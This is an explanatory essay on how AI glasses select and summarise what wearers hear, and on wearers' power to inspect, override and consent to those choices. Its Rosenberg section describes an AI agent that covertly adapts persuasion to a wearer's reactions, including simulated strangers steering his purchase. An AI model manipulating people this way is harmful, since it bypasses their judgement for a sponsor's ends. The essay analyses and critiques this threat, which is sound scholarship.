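# Who decides what matters in view: wearers' control over how AI glasses select and summarise their surroundings

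## How AI glasses choose what to tell their wearer

AI glasses have a camera, microphones and a connection to an AI model that can answer questions about whatever is in front of the wearer. A tourist can ask what a parking sign means, or a cook what to make from the ingredients on a table, and hear the reply from a small speaker near the ear. The glasses and software together form an egocentric AI assistant, an AI system that interprets the world through a head-worn camera and microphones and reports to the wearer. Anyone else the camera or microphones can pick up is a bystander. EssilorLuxottica, the eyewear company that works with Meta, sold 7 million pairs of AI glasses in 2025, according to KSL's *Google knows smart glasses have a privacy problem*, a CNN report from November 2026.

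The sensors in AI glasses take in far more than anyone could describe, store or listen to, so a system selects a little to tell the wearer and drops the rest, usually without indicating that it left anything out. The wearer or the company that made the glasses may set the rule for what stays, or the rule may have come out of a model's training without anyone in particular setting it. Each case raises the question of whether the wearer can find out what the system dropped, change the rule or meaningfully agree to it.

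### What is inside the frames

Most current AI glasses have similar hardware. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve products and found that they typically have a 12-megapixel camera, three to six microphones and a motion sensor that tracks head movement. Research devices such as Meta's Aria Gen 2 add eye tracking, which lets the system measure directly where the wearer is looking. The battery usually holds 200 to 300 milliampere-hours, less than a twentieth of a typical phone's capacity.

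That battery explains much of the design. Some models, including Xiaomi's AI Glasses, have two chips. A very low-power chip monitors the motion sensor and listens for a wake word through the microphones, while the main processor sleeps until something happens. Neither chip can run a large vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text and answers in text. The glasses therefore send the more demanding work to a data centre, often through a phone. Samsung's first pair relies on a connected phone for heavier AI work, as Keverenge (2026) reported in *Samsung's first Android XR smart glasses finally have a launch window*. The wearer receives the answer through a speaker or, on some models, a small display in the lens.

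Zhang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *From Seeing to Acting*, write the whole arrangement as a single function:

(yₜ, sₜ₊₁, αₜ) = F(oₜ, sₜ, qₜ; B)

On the right, *o* is the recent stream of observations (images, sound, motion, gaze and the device's permissions), *s* is what the system has stored, and *q* is what the wearer wants. *B* is the budget of weight, power, heat and network. On the left are the feedback to the wearer, *y*; the updated store; and any action, *α*, such as setting a reminder. The engineering problem is to find the *F* that maximises expected utility, *U*(*y*, *α*, *s*), while keeping delay, energy use, heat, privacy risk and social disruption below fixed limits.

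Two symbols in the formula, *q* and *U*, matter for the wearer's control. Zhang and colleagues allow *q* to be "explicit or inferred", so the wearer can ask a question herself, or the system can infer what she wants and supply both the question and the answer. The formula doesn't specify whose utility *U* is or who defines it. That is reasonable in an engineering survey, but this is where a wearer would have to be given a say.

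### One walk through a market

Suppose a woman walks through a street market for half an hour, wearing glasses that give proactive assistance, which is help the system offers without being asked. The numbers here are invented to illustrate the process. The camera takes one frame a second, or 1,800 in total. A trigger that uses little compute passes 120 of them, and the vision-language model describes 40 of those. Memory keeps 5, and the speaker delivers one remark.

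A stage at which the system keeps some information and drops the rest is a selection point, and the walk contains five: sensing, describing, storing, presenting and sending on. At each of them some importance criterion is at work, that is, a rule, a learned score or an instruction by which the system ranks what it could keep or say. (How researchers build such criteria is a subject of its own.)

*Sensing.* The camera's frame rate and direction limit what the system can select before the trigger runs. The camera takes far fewer than the 54,000 frames that ordinary video would have produced at thirty frames a second, and it never points behind the wearer. Suppose the trigger then passes a frame only when her head is still and the picture has changed. She doesn't stop as she passes a handwritten notice that the market will close early today, so the trigger discards the frame before it reaches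 any component that could have read the notice. The trigger is the least capable part of the system, yet it discards 1,680 frames, about 93 per cent of everything the system will drop on this walk, and no later stage can recover them.

At the description stage, the model skips 80 of the remaining 120 frames, perhaps as near-duplicates, and turns 40 into text. Counting those 40 as kept overstates how much the wearer receives, because a description can omit important details. "A cheese stall with several customers" may be true and still leave out the prices, the allergy card and the stallholder waving at her. Makers also remove information deliberately at this stage. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them* that Google designed its new glasses to redact bystanders' faces before its Gemini model processes a picture. There is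 a good reason for such a rule, but the wearer does not choose it, and she could not learn from the frame whether the woman at the stall was her sister.

*Storing.* The assistant's memory keeps five descriptions, perhaps those of the stalls where she bought something. The bench where she put down her umbrella is not among them. When she asks that evening where the umbrella is, the assistant has no record of one. She can't tell whether the camera missed it, the model left it out of a description, or the memory discarded the description. A false memory may be worse than a missing one. Zhang and colleagues point out that a wearer can retry after a wrong answer, whereas a false memory can keep affecting her long afterwards. If the memory wrongly places the umbrella at the cheese stall, each later answer about it will be based on that error.

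*Presenting.* At 150 words a minute, forty descriptions of thirty words each would take eight minutes to read out, more than a quarter of the walk, so she hears only that there is a coffee stall on her left. She can't tell from this remark alone whether the stall was chosen because she likes coffee, because it was close, or because somebody paid for the mention. Samsung (2026) advertises similar glasses that read "key information" aloud, and Samsung has also promised summarised notifications for important texts and suggestions such as a coffee shop on the wearer's walking route. A person or a model has to decide which texts are important.

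*Sending on.* This step is listed last, but part of it happens earlier. To get forty descriptions from a model in a data centre, the glasses had to transmit at least forty pictures, and a wearer who heard one sentence about coffee has no reason to suspect that. What happens to the pictures afterwards depends on the company. EFF, an American digital-rights group, warns that company employees may be able to look at what wearers record, and that Meta keeps recordings of conversations with its assistant by default unless the wearer deletes them.

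Glasses on sale today mostly wait for a request instead of commenting throughout a walk. With the Google and Samsung pair, the wearer taps the frame or says "Hey Google", according to 9to5Google's *These are the first Android XR audio glasses* (2026), so her request acts as the trigger. This gives her real control and removes the worst of the loss at the sensing stage, at least for things she already knows to ask about, but it doesn't give her control over the later stages. When she prompts them, Samsung's glasses can capture a whiteboard and organise the key information in a notes app, but Samsung's software decides which information is key.

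### Inspect, override, consent

Control over the glasses includes three separate powers. Inspecting means finding out what the system selected, what it left out and why. Overriding means changing a selection, or the criterion behind it, once or permanently. Consenting means giving informed, specific and revocable agreement to a kind of processing.

A wearer can have one of these without the others. An off switch, for example, gives her a complete override at the sensing stage, but it doesn't let her change how the model summarises a scene while the camera is on, or find out what earlier summaries left out. If the remark about coffee annoys her, she can stop it only by losing everything else the camera provides.

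Yuan and colleagues note that users of Rokid's glasses can switch between several AI models, including DeepSeek and Qwen. This gives the wearer some control, since a different model will probably describe the cheese stall differently. But she still can't see how either model decides what to mention, and switching models doesn't let her tell the new one that allergy cards matter to her.

A wearer could also be able to inspect a selection but not override it. An app could show her that the trigger skipped 1,680 frames because she was walking, but offer no setting to change that. And someone might knowingly consent to a selection she can neither check nor adjust, much as a patient accepts a surgeon's judgement about what to mention during an operation.

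The powers depend on each other. Consent has to be informed, and it is hard to see how a wearer could be informed about a criterion that nobody can show her. Consent must also be revocable, so she needs at least a crude override, the ability to stop. A wearer who clicked "agree" during setup without knowing that a trigger exists has hardly agreed to that trigger.

To let the wearer look through everything the system dropped, the system would have to save 1,680 frames of other people's faces so that one person could check whether it was right to drop them. Bystanders have an obvious interest in those frames not being kept. The glasses could instead show her the rule for dropping frames, which doesn't require saving them. If she had read that the glasses skip pictures taken while she walks, she would have known that they might miss a notice, and no bystander would have been exposed. But this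 works only where the criterion can be stated in a line, as a trigger's rule can. If the criterion is a learned score inside a vision-language model, a line may not be enough, and it is much harder to explain honestly why a frame was dropped.

### Processing without capture

Processing means analysing what the sensors receive, and capture means saving an image, a sound or a description of it. The distinction hardly mattered in ordinary photography, because people pressed the shutter to keep the picture. AI glasses can analyse images without saving them, so a wearer who never takes a photograph may still have had hundreds of images analysed.

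Manufacturers build this separation into the hardware. Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025), a short paper on how its glasses signal to other people, divides uses of the camera into "active capture", meaning photos and videos saved for later, and "AI features", such as translating a menu. A small light on the frame comes on for active capture and stays off for AI features. Meta argues that if the light blinked for every AI request, people would soon stop noticing it and would miss it when it mattered. For AI features, the company promises other safeguards, such as removing key identifying information. On the first Ray-Ban Meta glasses, from 2023, however, the light comes on for every use of the camera because of how the device works inside.

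The argument from habituation is reasonable for bystanders, though it assumes that saving is what they mind. It also sorts uses by what the wearer intends, not by what the system retains. Nobody took a photograph at the market, so the five descriptions were not active capture in Meta's sense. But the system still stores some information about the cheese stall and its customers, which an assistant can retrieve a month later, so a saved description is a capture even if no picture is kept.

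Google distinguishes between saved pictures and questions to Gemini in nearly the same way. The light on its glasses comes on when the wearer takes a photo or video for the gallery. KSL reports that the face redaction covers questions to Gemini but not saved pictures, and Pogorelec adds that Google keeps the images behind those questions out of the user's Gemini history. This seems to protect the privacy of people in the frame, but it also makes Gemini's mistakes harder to inspect. If Gemini misreads a label, the history won't contain the picture that would let the wearer see how.

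### From Steve Mann to Gemini

The inventor Steve Mann began building wearable cameras in the 1970s. His EyeTap records what the eye sees and overlays computer images on it. An early version consisted of a backpack computer wired to a camera and viewfinder on a helmet. Mann used such equipment to keep track of names, places and to-do lists. Because he designed the equipment he wore, the question of who set its rules hardly came up.

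Microsoft's SenseCam, which health researchers took up in the 2000s and used mainly with people who had memory loss, relied on sensors to trigger its camera. It hung around the neck and took a wide-angle photograph when the temperature, the light or the wearer's movement changed, up to 2,000 pictures a day and later 4,000. Software could divide a day into events and use one picture to represent a hundred. Physical change is a crude test of importance, since a long talk in an evenly lit room might produce fewer pictures than a trip in and out of shops. But SenseCam's selection was fairly easy to inspect, because anyone could understand the rule and the wearer could replay a whole day's pictures in a few minutes.

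Google Glass followed around 2013, with a small display above the eye and a camera. Yuan and colleagues describe the devices of that period as attempts to fit a smartphone's functions into eyewear before the hardware and the apps were ready. Fortune (2025) called Glass's debut "polarizing", and the device remained in use mainly in factories and warehouses, where it guided workers through set procedures. For some years afterwards, manufacturers sold camera, display and audio glasses as separate products.

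Ray-Ban Meta, released in September 2023, connected its camera and audio to a multimodal AI model. It had no display, so wearers received the model's selections as speech. In September 2025, Meta Ray-Ban Display added a screen for one eye and a wristband for input. Zhang and colleagues think this combination makes it easier for wearers to confirm and correct what the system does. They do not call it a proven platform for personal memory, which would require evidence that wearers can trace, correct and delete what it stores.

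Google and Samsung, the latest companies to enter the market, opened pre-orders for their glasses in South Korea and the United States on 12 November 2026 (Shaik, 2026, *Samsung's Intelligent Eyewear glasses go on pre-order today in Korea and US*), and sales are to begin on 10 December, at prices from $395. A version with a display in the lens will come later. The first version has only speakers, so Gemini has to describe a street in no more words than the wearer is willing to hear.

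## Philosophical arguments about devices that direct attention

When Gemini describes a street in a few words, it directs the wearer's attention to some things and away from everything else. Philosophers and engineers have argued since the 1990s about whether a device should do that, and on whose authority.

Most philosophical arguments about devices that direct attention concern augmented reality, which places virtual objects in a person's view of the real world. Most AI glasses today instead speak or show a little text. Nijholt (2022), in *Augmented Reality*, calls a scene with useful labels on it "annotated reality", because the look of the world stays the same. Some of the arguments below are much weaker when applied to a device that can only annotate or talk, while others are just as strong.

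### Mann's filter

In *Mediated Reality*, an article for *Linux Journal*, Steve Mann called it theft when advertisers take people's visual attention without asking. One of his examples was an advertisement on the boom of a parking lot, where drivers look for road signs. His remedy was opaque sunglasses with a sensor on the outside that turns incoming light into numbers, a wearable computer that receives the numbers, and a display on the inside that turns the computer's output back into light. The wearer seems to be looking through clear glass if the computer leaves the numbers unchanged, but it can also change them to show, for example, a waterfall in place of a billboard. Mann called this mediated reality and valued it mainly because it could remove things from view.

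His argument runs roughly like this:

1. A person's attention is valuable, and other people take it without permission.
2. A device between the eye and the world can remove, replace or add anything the person sees.
3. Whoever sets the rules of that device decides what goes and what stays.
4. So the device serves whoever sets the rules, and it protects the wearer's attention only if she sets them.

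This conclusion goes further than Mann's own wording, but he believed something close to it. He compared the wearable computer to a second brain and warned against filling it with software that somebody else owns. In a text in the archive of Ars Electronica, the Austrian festival of art and technology, he contrasted self-determination with absolute trust in governments, corporations and "other unseen authorities". *Wearable Computing* (Mann, 2001) adds that the wearer should always be able to override any automated process manually and see how the device's inputs affect its processing.

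An engineer has since built an ad blocker for the physical world on Snap's Spectacles, a pair of augmented reality glasses, according to ISPR's *Engineer creates ad-block for the real world with augmented reality glasses*, so the friendly version of the filter is possible. Mann, however, had in mind rules that a person could write down and read. He wanted no advertisements for cars, cleaning products or condoms, but he welcomed any for the components he needed to build his next computer. A wearer could own every line of software in her glasses and still be unable to tell why a vision-language model mentioned the coffee stall, because nobody wrote a rule about stalls. Mann also expected most people to hire consultants to configure their systems, in which case the consultant sets the rules. The wearer can fire him, which is a kind of override, but that doesn't help her inspect his work.

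The argument also assumes that somebody controls the filter. *All Reality* (Mann, Furness and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes deliberate mediation from unintended mediation, which happens whenever a technology stands between people and their surroundings. For example, the trigger at the market dropped the handwritten notice to save battery, and nobody would have gained from hiding it.

Mann's own camera avoided this problem by delaying the selection. It always kept the last five minutes in a loop, and the wearer could press a key afterwards to save them. He imagines a customer who pays with a $20 bill, gets change for a ten and realises a minute later. The customer can still save the recording, even though no automatic trigger identified the bill as important beforehand. Letting the wearer decide late usually means recording other people without their knowledge, as happens to the cashier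 in this example.

### Turner's three problems

Mann thought people would own their filters. Turner (2022), in *Augmented Reality, Augmented Epistemology, and the Real-World Web*, asks what happens if advertising companies run them instead. He imagines glasses that have replaced the smartphone and put web content, some of it photorealistic, into the wearer's view. He expects three familiar online problems to get worse.

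*The augmented attention economy.* Companies that live on advertising profit from holding people's attention, and glasses would give them better data for doing so, including where the wearer looks. Turner argues that virtual objects are also unusually hard to ignore. He borrows the psychologist J. J. Gibson's idea of an affordance, an opportunity for action that people perceive in a thing, such as when they see that a mug can be grasped. Turner holds that affordances also invite the action, and that virtual objects chiefly invite attention. He concludes that wearers will find it even harder than smartphone users do to stick to what they meant to do.

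People might use such glasses sparingly, or get used to them as city dwellers get used to noise and signs. Turner grants that his worry is speculative and defends a weaker claim, that distraction is likely to get worse if present incentives continue. That claim is reasonable, but it depends heavily on the business model. If people paid for the glasses outright, the virtual objects would be just as tempting, but the makers would not have the same motive to add more. Glasses with only speakers have no virtual objects. Turner also takes from James Williams, who writes on technology and attention, the point that the main danger is losing control of attention, more than running out of it. That point applies to both kinds of glasses, since even one remark a day could matter if it always determined where the wearer bought her coffee.

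Turner takes the term "augmented scepticism" from the philosopher Orestis Palermos. Normally, seeing a couch in decent light is enough to know that it is there. If virtual couches were common and looked exactly like real ones, people would have to touch the couch or walk round it first. Turner doesn't think that knowledge of ordinary objects would become impossible, but it would take more work, and people could get hurt if they sat on a virtual couch or walked into a real wall. The argument depends on convincing fakes, which a voice in the ear can't produce. A sighted wearer who doubts a spoken description can usually look for herself. She is nearer to the situation Turner describes when the thing is behind her or out of sight, and a blind wearer is in that situation most of the time.

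*Other augmented minds.* Two people with opposite politics walk through the same city. One believes it is dirty and full of crime, and her glasses bring the litter and graffiti into sharp focus. The other believes it is pleasant, and his glasses hide them. Each therefore sees more evidence for what they already believed. Since neither can see what the other saw, they will struggle to work out why they disagree, and Turner fears that public debate would suffer.

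Tretter, Hahn and Dabrock, in *Towards a smart glasses society*, answer that people never had unmediated access to the world and have always had to negotiate a shared reality. Their example is the 2017 dispute over the size of the crowd at Donald Trump's inauguration, which arose without smart glasses. They think data exploitation and surveillance are more immediate dangers. Their argument rebuts the idea that glasses would end an age of unmediated access, but it answers Turner's particular complaint less well. People arguing about the crowd could compare two photographs, whereas two wearers who had heard different accounts of a street would first have to find out that the accounts differed, and would then need a record of both.

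### What an addition takes away

Both of Turner's city walkers have glasses that slant the scene. The philosopher William Hasselberger, who directs the Digital Ethics Laboratory at the Catholic University of Portugal, makes a claim that also applies to glasses that don't. He writes that augmented reality redirects attention as well as adding things to perceptual experience. If glasses only added things, a wearer with useless additions would be annoyed but lose nothing else.

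People can attend to only a little at a time, so a label or a remark draws attention away from whatever they would otherwise have noticed. One can therefore argue that the wearer loses something even when the label or remark is true and the device hides nothing. If the woman at the market turns left to look at the coffee stall, she may not see who is waving at her on the right.

How much attention a remark takes up is a question for experiments on noticing. A remark can also free attention, as spoken directions do for someone who would otherwise be staring at a map. No instrument treats everything alike. Nijholt repeats an example from the philosophy of technology, the sound recorder, which picks up many sounds that people don't perceive, while human listeners focus on the ones that matter to them. A requirement that glasses never redirect attention would rule out glasses altogether. Hasselberger's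 claim is probably true, but it is an objection only when the device sends attention somewhere the wearer would not have wanted it to go, or gives her no say in the matter.

### Guides, maps and friends

People have always let others direct their attention. A museum guide walks past most of the paintings, a street map leaves out the trees, and a friend says "look up" at the right moment. Few people feel that this costs them any autonomy. A defender of AI glasses can build on that:

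1. A choice is a person's own if it fits values that she would endorse on reflection.
2. A wearer can endorse a criterion for what her glasses mention, and she can withdraw from it later.
3. So glasses that follow the criterion carry out her choice and don't replace it.

In *Human Enhancement and Augmented Reality*, Gordon (2024) argues that two objections to drugs that improve thinking, that they make achievements less valuable and people less authentic, do not succeed against augmented reality. In her main example, two heart surgeons each realise that a patient is at risk of a complication. The first works this out from the monitors, the medical record and the surrounding tissue. The second looks only at the heart, because her glasses overlay the other information. Gordon thinks the second surgeon still deserves the credit, since an amateur with the same overlay would not have recognised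 the risk. Helpful presentation is common without such devices too. In a well-known experiment by the psychologist Karl Duncker, people found it easier to see that a box could hold a candle when the box came without tacks in it, and they still get the credit for seeing it.

Some philosophers hold that people are authentic when they act on values they endorse on reflection. By that standard, a surgeon who endorses help from the glasses acts authentically by using it, and might be less authentic if she refused it. Others tie authenticity to a fixed core self. Gordon replies that using tools is at least compatible with being who one is. Gordon contrasts the glasses with an imagined brain implant that would think for its user.

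These are good answers to the objections she considers. But Gordon stipulates that the second surgeon's overlay shows all the other relevant information, so somebody has already decided, correctly, what was relevant. Suppose the overlay leaves out an old allergy. The surgeon reasons as well as before and still deserves credit for her reasoning, but the patient gets the wrong drug. Gordon shows that the wearer's thinking can remain her own, but doesn't discuss who chose the information she reasons from.

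The requirement that the wearer endorse the criterion and be able to withdraw is meant to fill this gap. *Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026), a design framework for AI in headsets and glasses, has nearly the same requirement, that users be able to endorse, contest and override what the system does. Piumsomboon starts from three philosophical accounts of manipulation, as bypassing someone's reasoning, tricking them or pressuring them. The framework counters bypassing with support that strengthens the user's own judgement, trickery with disclosure of the system's intent and uncertainty, and pressure with a way out. An exit alone is not enough, because a wearer whom the device has tricked sees no reason to use it. Piumsomboon concedes that choosing what to disclose is itself a value judgement.

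A tour guide who takes commission from a carpet shop might lead his group along the same streets as an honest guide and tell them nothing false. The group would still be right to feel cheated on learning of the commission, because they had agreed to follow a guide and not a salesman. The delegation reply therefore works for a wearer who has asked her glasses to put allergy cards first, knows that they do so and can turn the setting off. It is a much weaker defence for a company whose customers accepted a default.

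### The case for perceptual rights

O'Hagan, Gugenheimer and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting People, Places & Media*, doubt that each wearer's consent is enough. They expect everyday augmented reality to become so useful that people will be no more able to opt out of it than out of smartphones. Whoever runs it will be able to alter what wearers perceive. They argue that existing human rights don't properly cover this, and neither do the digital rights and "neurorights" that others have proposed. They therefore want societies to agree on perceptual rights, a new kind of human right, before the devices spread.

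The paper divides the problem into three parts. *Perceptual autonomy* concerns who may mediate a person's perception, and *perceptual agency* concerns which people, places and things anyone may alter in someone's view. The third part, intent, concerns whether a change is meant to manipulate the wearer or to spread false information.

Their case of a shopper shows why intent needs separate treatment. She has agreed to let her glasses guide her to vinyl records on sale. The system might then show her only one company's offers, mislead her about the discount available online, or send her to a different shop to pay. She consented to the guidance without knowing what it was for. In another of their cases, the wearers do know the purpose. Supporters of a presidential candidate install a layer made by the campaign, which adds its message to what they see and may remove the other side's posters.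 These wearers endorse the criterion and can withdraw at any time, so they meet every condition of the delegation reply. If something is still wrong, it is closer to Turner's worry about people who no longer share a world, since these wearers don't lack autonomy.

The premise that nobody will be able to opt out looks premature, since people still manage very well without such glasses. O'Hagan and colleagues report two objections to the new human right they propose. One is that existing rights only need the right interpretation, and the other is that technical limits on the devices could prevent the harm. They reply that law is slow and usually punishes harm after it has happened, and that technical blocks disable useful functions along with harmful ones. The slowness of law also counts against their own proposal, since agreeing on a new human right would surely take longer than reinterpreting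 an old one.

The proposed rights also conflict. If someone gives himself a virtual rainbow to show support for LGBTQ+ people and a passer-by sets her glasses to remove it, her control over what she perceives reduces his control over how he appears. The authors suggest that some augmentations may have to count as real and unalterable, so that others would have to see them. That would be a large exception to a right to control what one perceives. They call their essay a provocation and leave the definitions to a later consensus. Their questions are still useful, even for audio-only glasses, where one can ask who chose the coffee stall, what they could leave out, and what they wanted.

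### Rosenberg's feedback loop

A wearer who endorses a criterion assumes that it will stay roughly the same. Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, describes a system that would change its tactics each time she reacted. He compares it to a thermostat. A sponsor would set the objective, as a homeowner sets the temperature, and an AI agent would try to influence the wearer, detect her reaction and adjust its approach until it achieved that objective.

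In his example, a man wearing augmented reality glasses sits in a coffeehouse. While he looks the other way, the system adds a simulated couple at the next table, who begin to chat about their new car. His attention drifts when they discuss the sound system, so they move on to the engine, and he leans in. He thinks they are real customers and never learns that the system was using his facial expressions to direct their conversation.

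Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. A message that adapts to a person's reactions persuades better than a fixed one.
2. AI glasses provide both the sensors to read the reactions and the means to deliver the message.
3. People can't hold their own against such an agent.
4. So, without regulation, companies or states could steer wearers' decisions without the wearers noticing.

Rosenberg supports the third step with seven asymmetries between agent and user. The agent has a profile of the user, who knows nothing real about the agent. It can read her emotions while displaying invented ones. It learns over repeated encounters which tactics work on her, even if it appears as a different character each time. It has more information to draw on and more training in persuasion, and he expects it to be more intelligent. Finally, people tend to defer to whoever seems more expert.

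A thermostat works because a heater reliably warms a house. It is an empirical question whether conversation changes people's intentions nearly as reliably, and Rosenberg describes the feedback loop without measuring one. He knows that human salespeople already watch faces and adjust, and he doesn't regard AI upselling as a threat to society. He is more worried about propaganda delivered by the same methods.

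In another respect, the argument depends on less advanced technology than his example suggests. Rosenberg distinguishes smart glasses, which annotate a view, from "true AR", in which people take virtual things for real ones. The simulated couple requires true AR, but the feedback loop doesn't. Glasses with a camera and a speaker but no display could mention the coffee stall, check whether the wearer walked over to it, and phrase the suggestion differently the next day, all without seeing her pupils.

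He proposes banning two practices outright. The first is the use of real-time feedback loops in which AI agents try to become more persuasive to the person they are talking to. The second is the copying of the user's face, voice, gestures or way of speaking by agents, because research suggests that people trust a face more when it includes some of their own features. He would also stop companies from keeping behavioural data that the glasses need only in the moment, limit their use of emotional data and require them to label promotional content.

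Regulators could probably enforce the ban on copying by comparing an avatar with the user. The ban on loops is harder to define. An assistant that gives shorter answers after hearing its wearer sigh at long ones follows the same cycle of acting, detecting and adjusting, and most people would want it to. The difference is the system's objective, which outsiders can't observe from a single conversation, so a regulator would have to look inside the system to find it.

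### Leaving out and altering

A device can omit something that is there, or alter it by changing it or putting something else in its place. O'Hagan and colleagues give an example of both, in which Pepsi could use a wearer's glasses to hide a Coca-Cola advertisement or rewrite it. They don't compare how easily the wearer would notice each.

A display hides something by adding something else over it. To erase a billboard, Mann's sunglasses had to cover it with a waterfall. Rosenberg imagines a city that hides a homeless encampment behind a simulated construction fence. An overlay like that can flicker or sit slightly in the wrong place, so the wearer may notice it. A spoken description that leaves out the cheese stall gives no such clue, because the wearer hears only the next remark, or silence.

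There is good reason to think that omission is harder to detect than alteration, at least in speech. A wearer who doubts an altered price can look at the sign, but an omission gives her nothing in particular to doubt. Every description leaves out nearly everything, so an omission isn't unusual either. Palermos would give virtual objects fluorescent borders, and Rosenberg would make virtual advertisements glow or shimmer. Rules like these would expose a false fence, but they can't mark a stall that a spoken description never mentions.

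An omission isn't always harder to catch than a false statement. A wearer of speaker-only glasses can still see the stall, and if she has eaten there before, she may wonder why the glasses skipped it. A misread price could go unnoticed for weeks if she never checks the sign. Her chance of catching either problem depends on whether she can perceive the thing for herself and has any reason to expect it. Turner's example of the sharpened litter is more awkward still, because those glasses only emphasise what is there, without hiding or inventing anything.

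A single check cannot reveal a *biased* omission. Suppose that four coffee stalls are equally close and the glasses mention only one. If the choice were random, the chance of hearing about that stall on five walks in a row would be about one in a thousand (1/4 to the fifth power), so by the fifth walk the wearer would have grounds for suspicion. But few wearers would notice the pattern, because they would have to remember all five remarks and know that the other three stalls existed.

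### What the arguments predict

Each argument has consequences that someone could go and look for.

| Argument | What one should observe if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Mann: the filter serves whoever sets its rules | On the same glasses in the same street, a new rule-setter changes the remarks in their own favour | Company-set and wearer-set rules lead to much the same remarks |
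| Turner: attention economy | Glasses funded by advertising interrupt more than glasses people pay for, and wearers stay distracted after months of use | Experienced wearers concentrate as well as people without glasses |
| Turner: augmented scepticism | People used to realistic virtual objects check real ones more often, or make more mistakes about them | They tell the two apart at a glance |
| Turner: other augmented minds | Wearers with different profiles get different accounts of one street and can't explain why they disagree | The accounts match, or wearers easily spot the difference |
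| Hasselberger: redirected attention | A true remark about one thing makes wearers notice less of what is around it | They notice as much as before, or more |
| Delegation | Wearers who chose the criterion, when they see what it dropped, approve of more of it than wearers who kept a default | Both groups object equally often |
| O'Hagan and colleagues: hidden intent | Wearers who agreed to guidance misjudge whose interest it serves | They judge it correctly |
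| Rosenberg: feedback loop | An agent that senses reactions grows more persuasive with each exchange, and stops improving when it loses the sensors | Sensing makes no difference |
| Omission is harder to detect | Wearers catch fewer missing items than altered ones, above all where they can't see for themselves | They catch both at the same rate |

Augmented scepticism is the only argument that researchers can't test until displays can produce a convincing virtual couch. They could test most of the others on glasses whose only output is a speaker. Two of the tests would need the manufacturer's help, because researchers would have to replace the rules that the glasses follow to test Mann's prediction, and disconnect the agent from its sensors to test Rosenberg's.

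## How research systems decide what is important

To test Mann's prediction on commercial glasses, a researcher would first have to find out which rules the glasses follow. Research teams publish their rules, sometimes including the exact thresholds and prompts (the written instructions a developer gives an AI model), so their papers are good evidence of who decided what a wearer would hear. The systems are prototypes, and studies of them are small, usually with twelve to twenty participants.

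### Importance according to strangers

A camera that runs all day produces hours of video in which very little happens, and early researchers mainly wanted to cut that video down. Lee, Ghosh and Grauman (2012), in *Discovering Important People and Objects for Egocentric Video Summarization*, trained a program to reduce a day's recording to a storyboard. The program divided frames into regions and scored each region on cues such as how close it was to the wearer's hands and to the centre of the frame, and how often it reappeared. The centre of the frame stood in for gaze because the camera didn't track the wearer's eyes.

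The researchers paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to mark what was important in example footage, and the program learned from these examples how much each cue should count. The standard of importance therefore came from strangers who had watched part of somebody else's day. Lee and his co-authors considered it a strength that the predictor didn't need retraining for each new wearer, and for a general tool it is. But two wearers with identical footage would get identical storyboards, even if one of them cared only about the birds. The cues also rank a mug held all afternoon above a letter read once and put down.

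Some later systems let the wearer decide what is important. *AiGet* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them, GazePointAR and G-VOILA, in which the wearer asks a question aloud and the system uses her gaze to work out which thing she means. If she looks at one jar on a crowded shelf and asks "What is this?", the system can tell that she means that jar. Her choice applies to one answer at a time, and if the system guesses wrong, she can look again and repeat the question.

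*Memento* (2025) describes a system that selects moments without the wearer having to ask a question. Wearable sensors, including electrodes that record the brain's electrical activity, detect the brief responses that occur when something holds her attention. The system treats these as "moments of significance" and turns them into cues that help her remember a visual search or a route. Recall with the cues was roughly 20 to 23 per cent better than free recall. Although this criterion comes from the wearer's body, it gives her less control than asking a question would, because she has little say over what startles her. A loud advertisement might produce a stronger response than the street name she will need on the way back.

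### A formula for what is interesting

Cai and colleagues wanted glasses that would tell people things they hadn't thought to ask about. Their system, AiGet, runs on augmented reality glasses with an eye tracker and comments on plants, buildings and groceries while the wearer walks or shops. Before building it, they studied what twelve people from a university wanted to know in such moments. Ten of them agreed that the information had to be new to them. Participants also liked information that matched their interests, helped with something they were doing or surprised them, and the researchers turned these wishes into a formula:

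score = novelty × (fit with preferences + usefulness + unexpectedness)

A language model marks each of the four factors 0 or 1, and AiGet keeps only items that score 2 or more. To reach that score, an item must be new and be marked 1 on at least two of the other three factors, which happens in only four of the sixteen possible combinations of marks.

Because novelty multiplies the other scores, anything that isn't new to the wearer scores zero. Suppose the woman at the market has a nut allergy and has listed healthy eating among her interests. On her first visit, the allergy card at the cheese stall is new to her, fits her interests and is useful, though hardly surprising. It scores 1 × (1 + 1 + 0) = 2, and she hears about it. A week later the card is no longer new, so it scores 0 × (1 + 1 + 0) = 0, although the walnut cheese is as dangerous to her as before. The notice about early closing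 might score 1 × (0 + 1 + 0) = 1 and fail, unless the model counted it as unexpected. Cai and colleagues designed AiGet for informal learning during undemanding activities, where it makes sense not to tell people what they already know, but the same rule would be dangerous in glasses that people relied on for safety.

An item reaches the formula only if the model has been triggered, which happens when at least twelve seconds have passed and the view has changed enough, when the wearer's eyes rest on a small area for a second, or when she presses a button and asks. The model also sorts her gaze into one of three patterns. If her eyes wander, it may choose something she hasn't noticed. If she skims a shelf, it chooses something on the shelf, and if she studies one product, it compares that product with nearby products. A filter then discards anything too similar to earlier remarks, and AiGet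 presents at most two items at a time.

In a laboratory test, the same twelve people rated remarks about nine moments each from their own recorded walks. AiGet beat a version without the rules, and another without either the rules or the wearer's profile, on every measure. This was to be expected, because these people had supplied the preferences behind the rules. The more informative finding is that adding a profile alone did not significantly improve the overall rating. One participant had listed Japanese culture and alcohol as interests, but such a list is apparently a poor guide to what matters to someone choosing a bottle. When the participant looked at Japanese alcohol in a shop, the version with only a profile explained Japanese drinking etiquette, whereas AiGet compared the gin on the shelf with the one beside it.

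The formula also led AiGet to withhold everything at only two of the 108 moments in the test. Eighteen people then used the system on campus, in shops and in a museum, and six of them continued for up to a week. AiGet gave them an average of 54.2 unrequested pieces of information per session, compared with 2.3 that they requested. They didn't seem to mind, rating the information 5.9 out of 7 for usefulness and the distraction only 2.2. But they could rate only the information they had received, and nobody asked them about the items that had scored 1.

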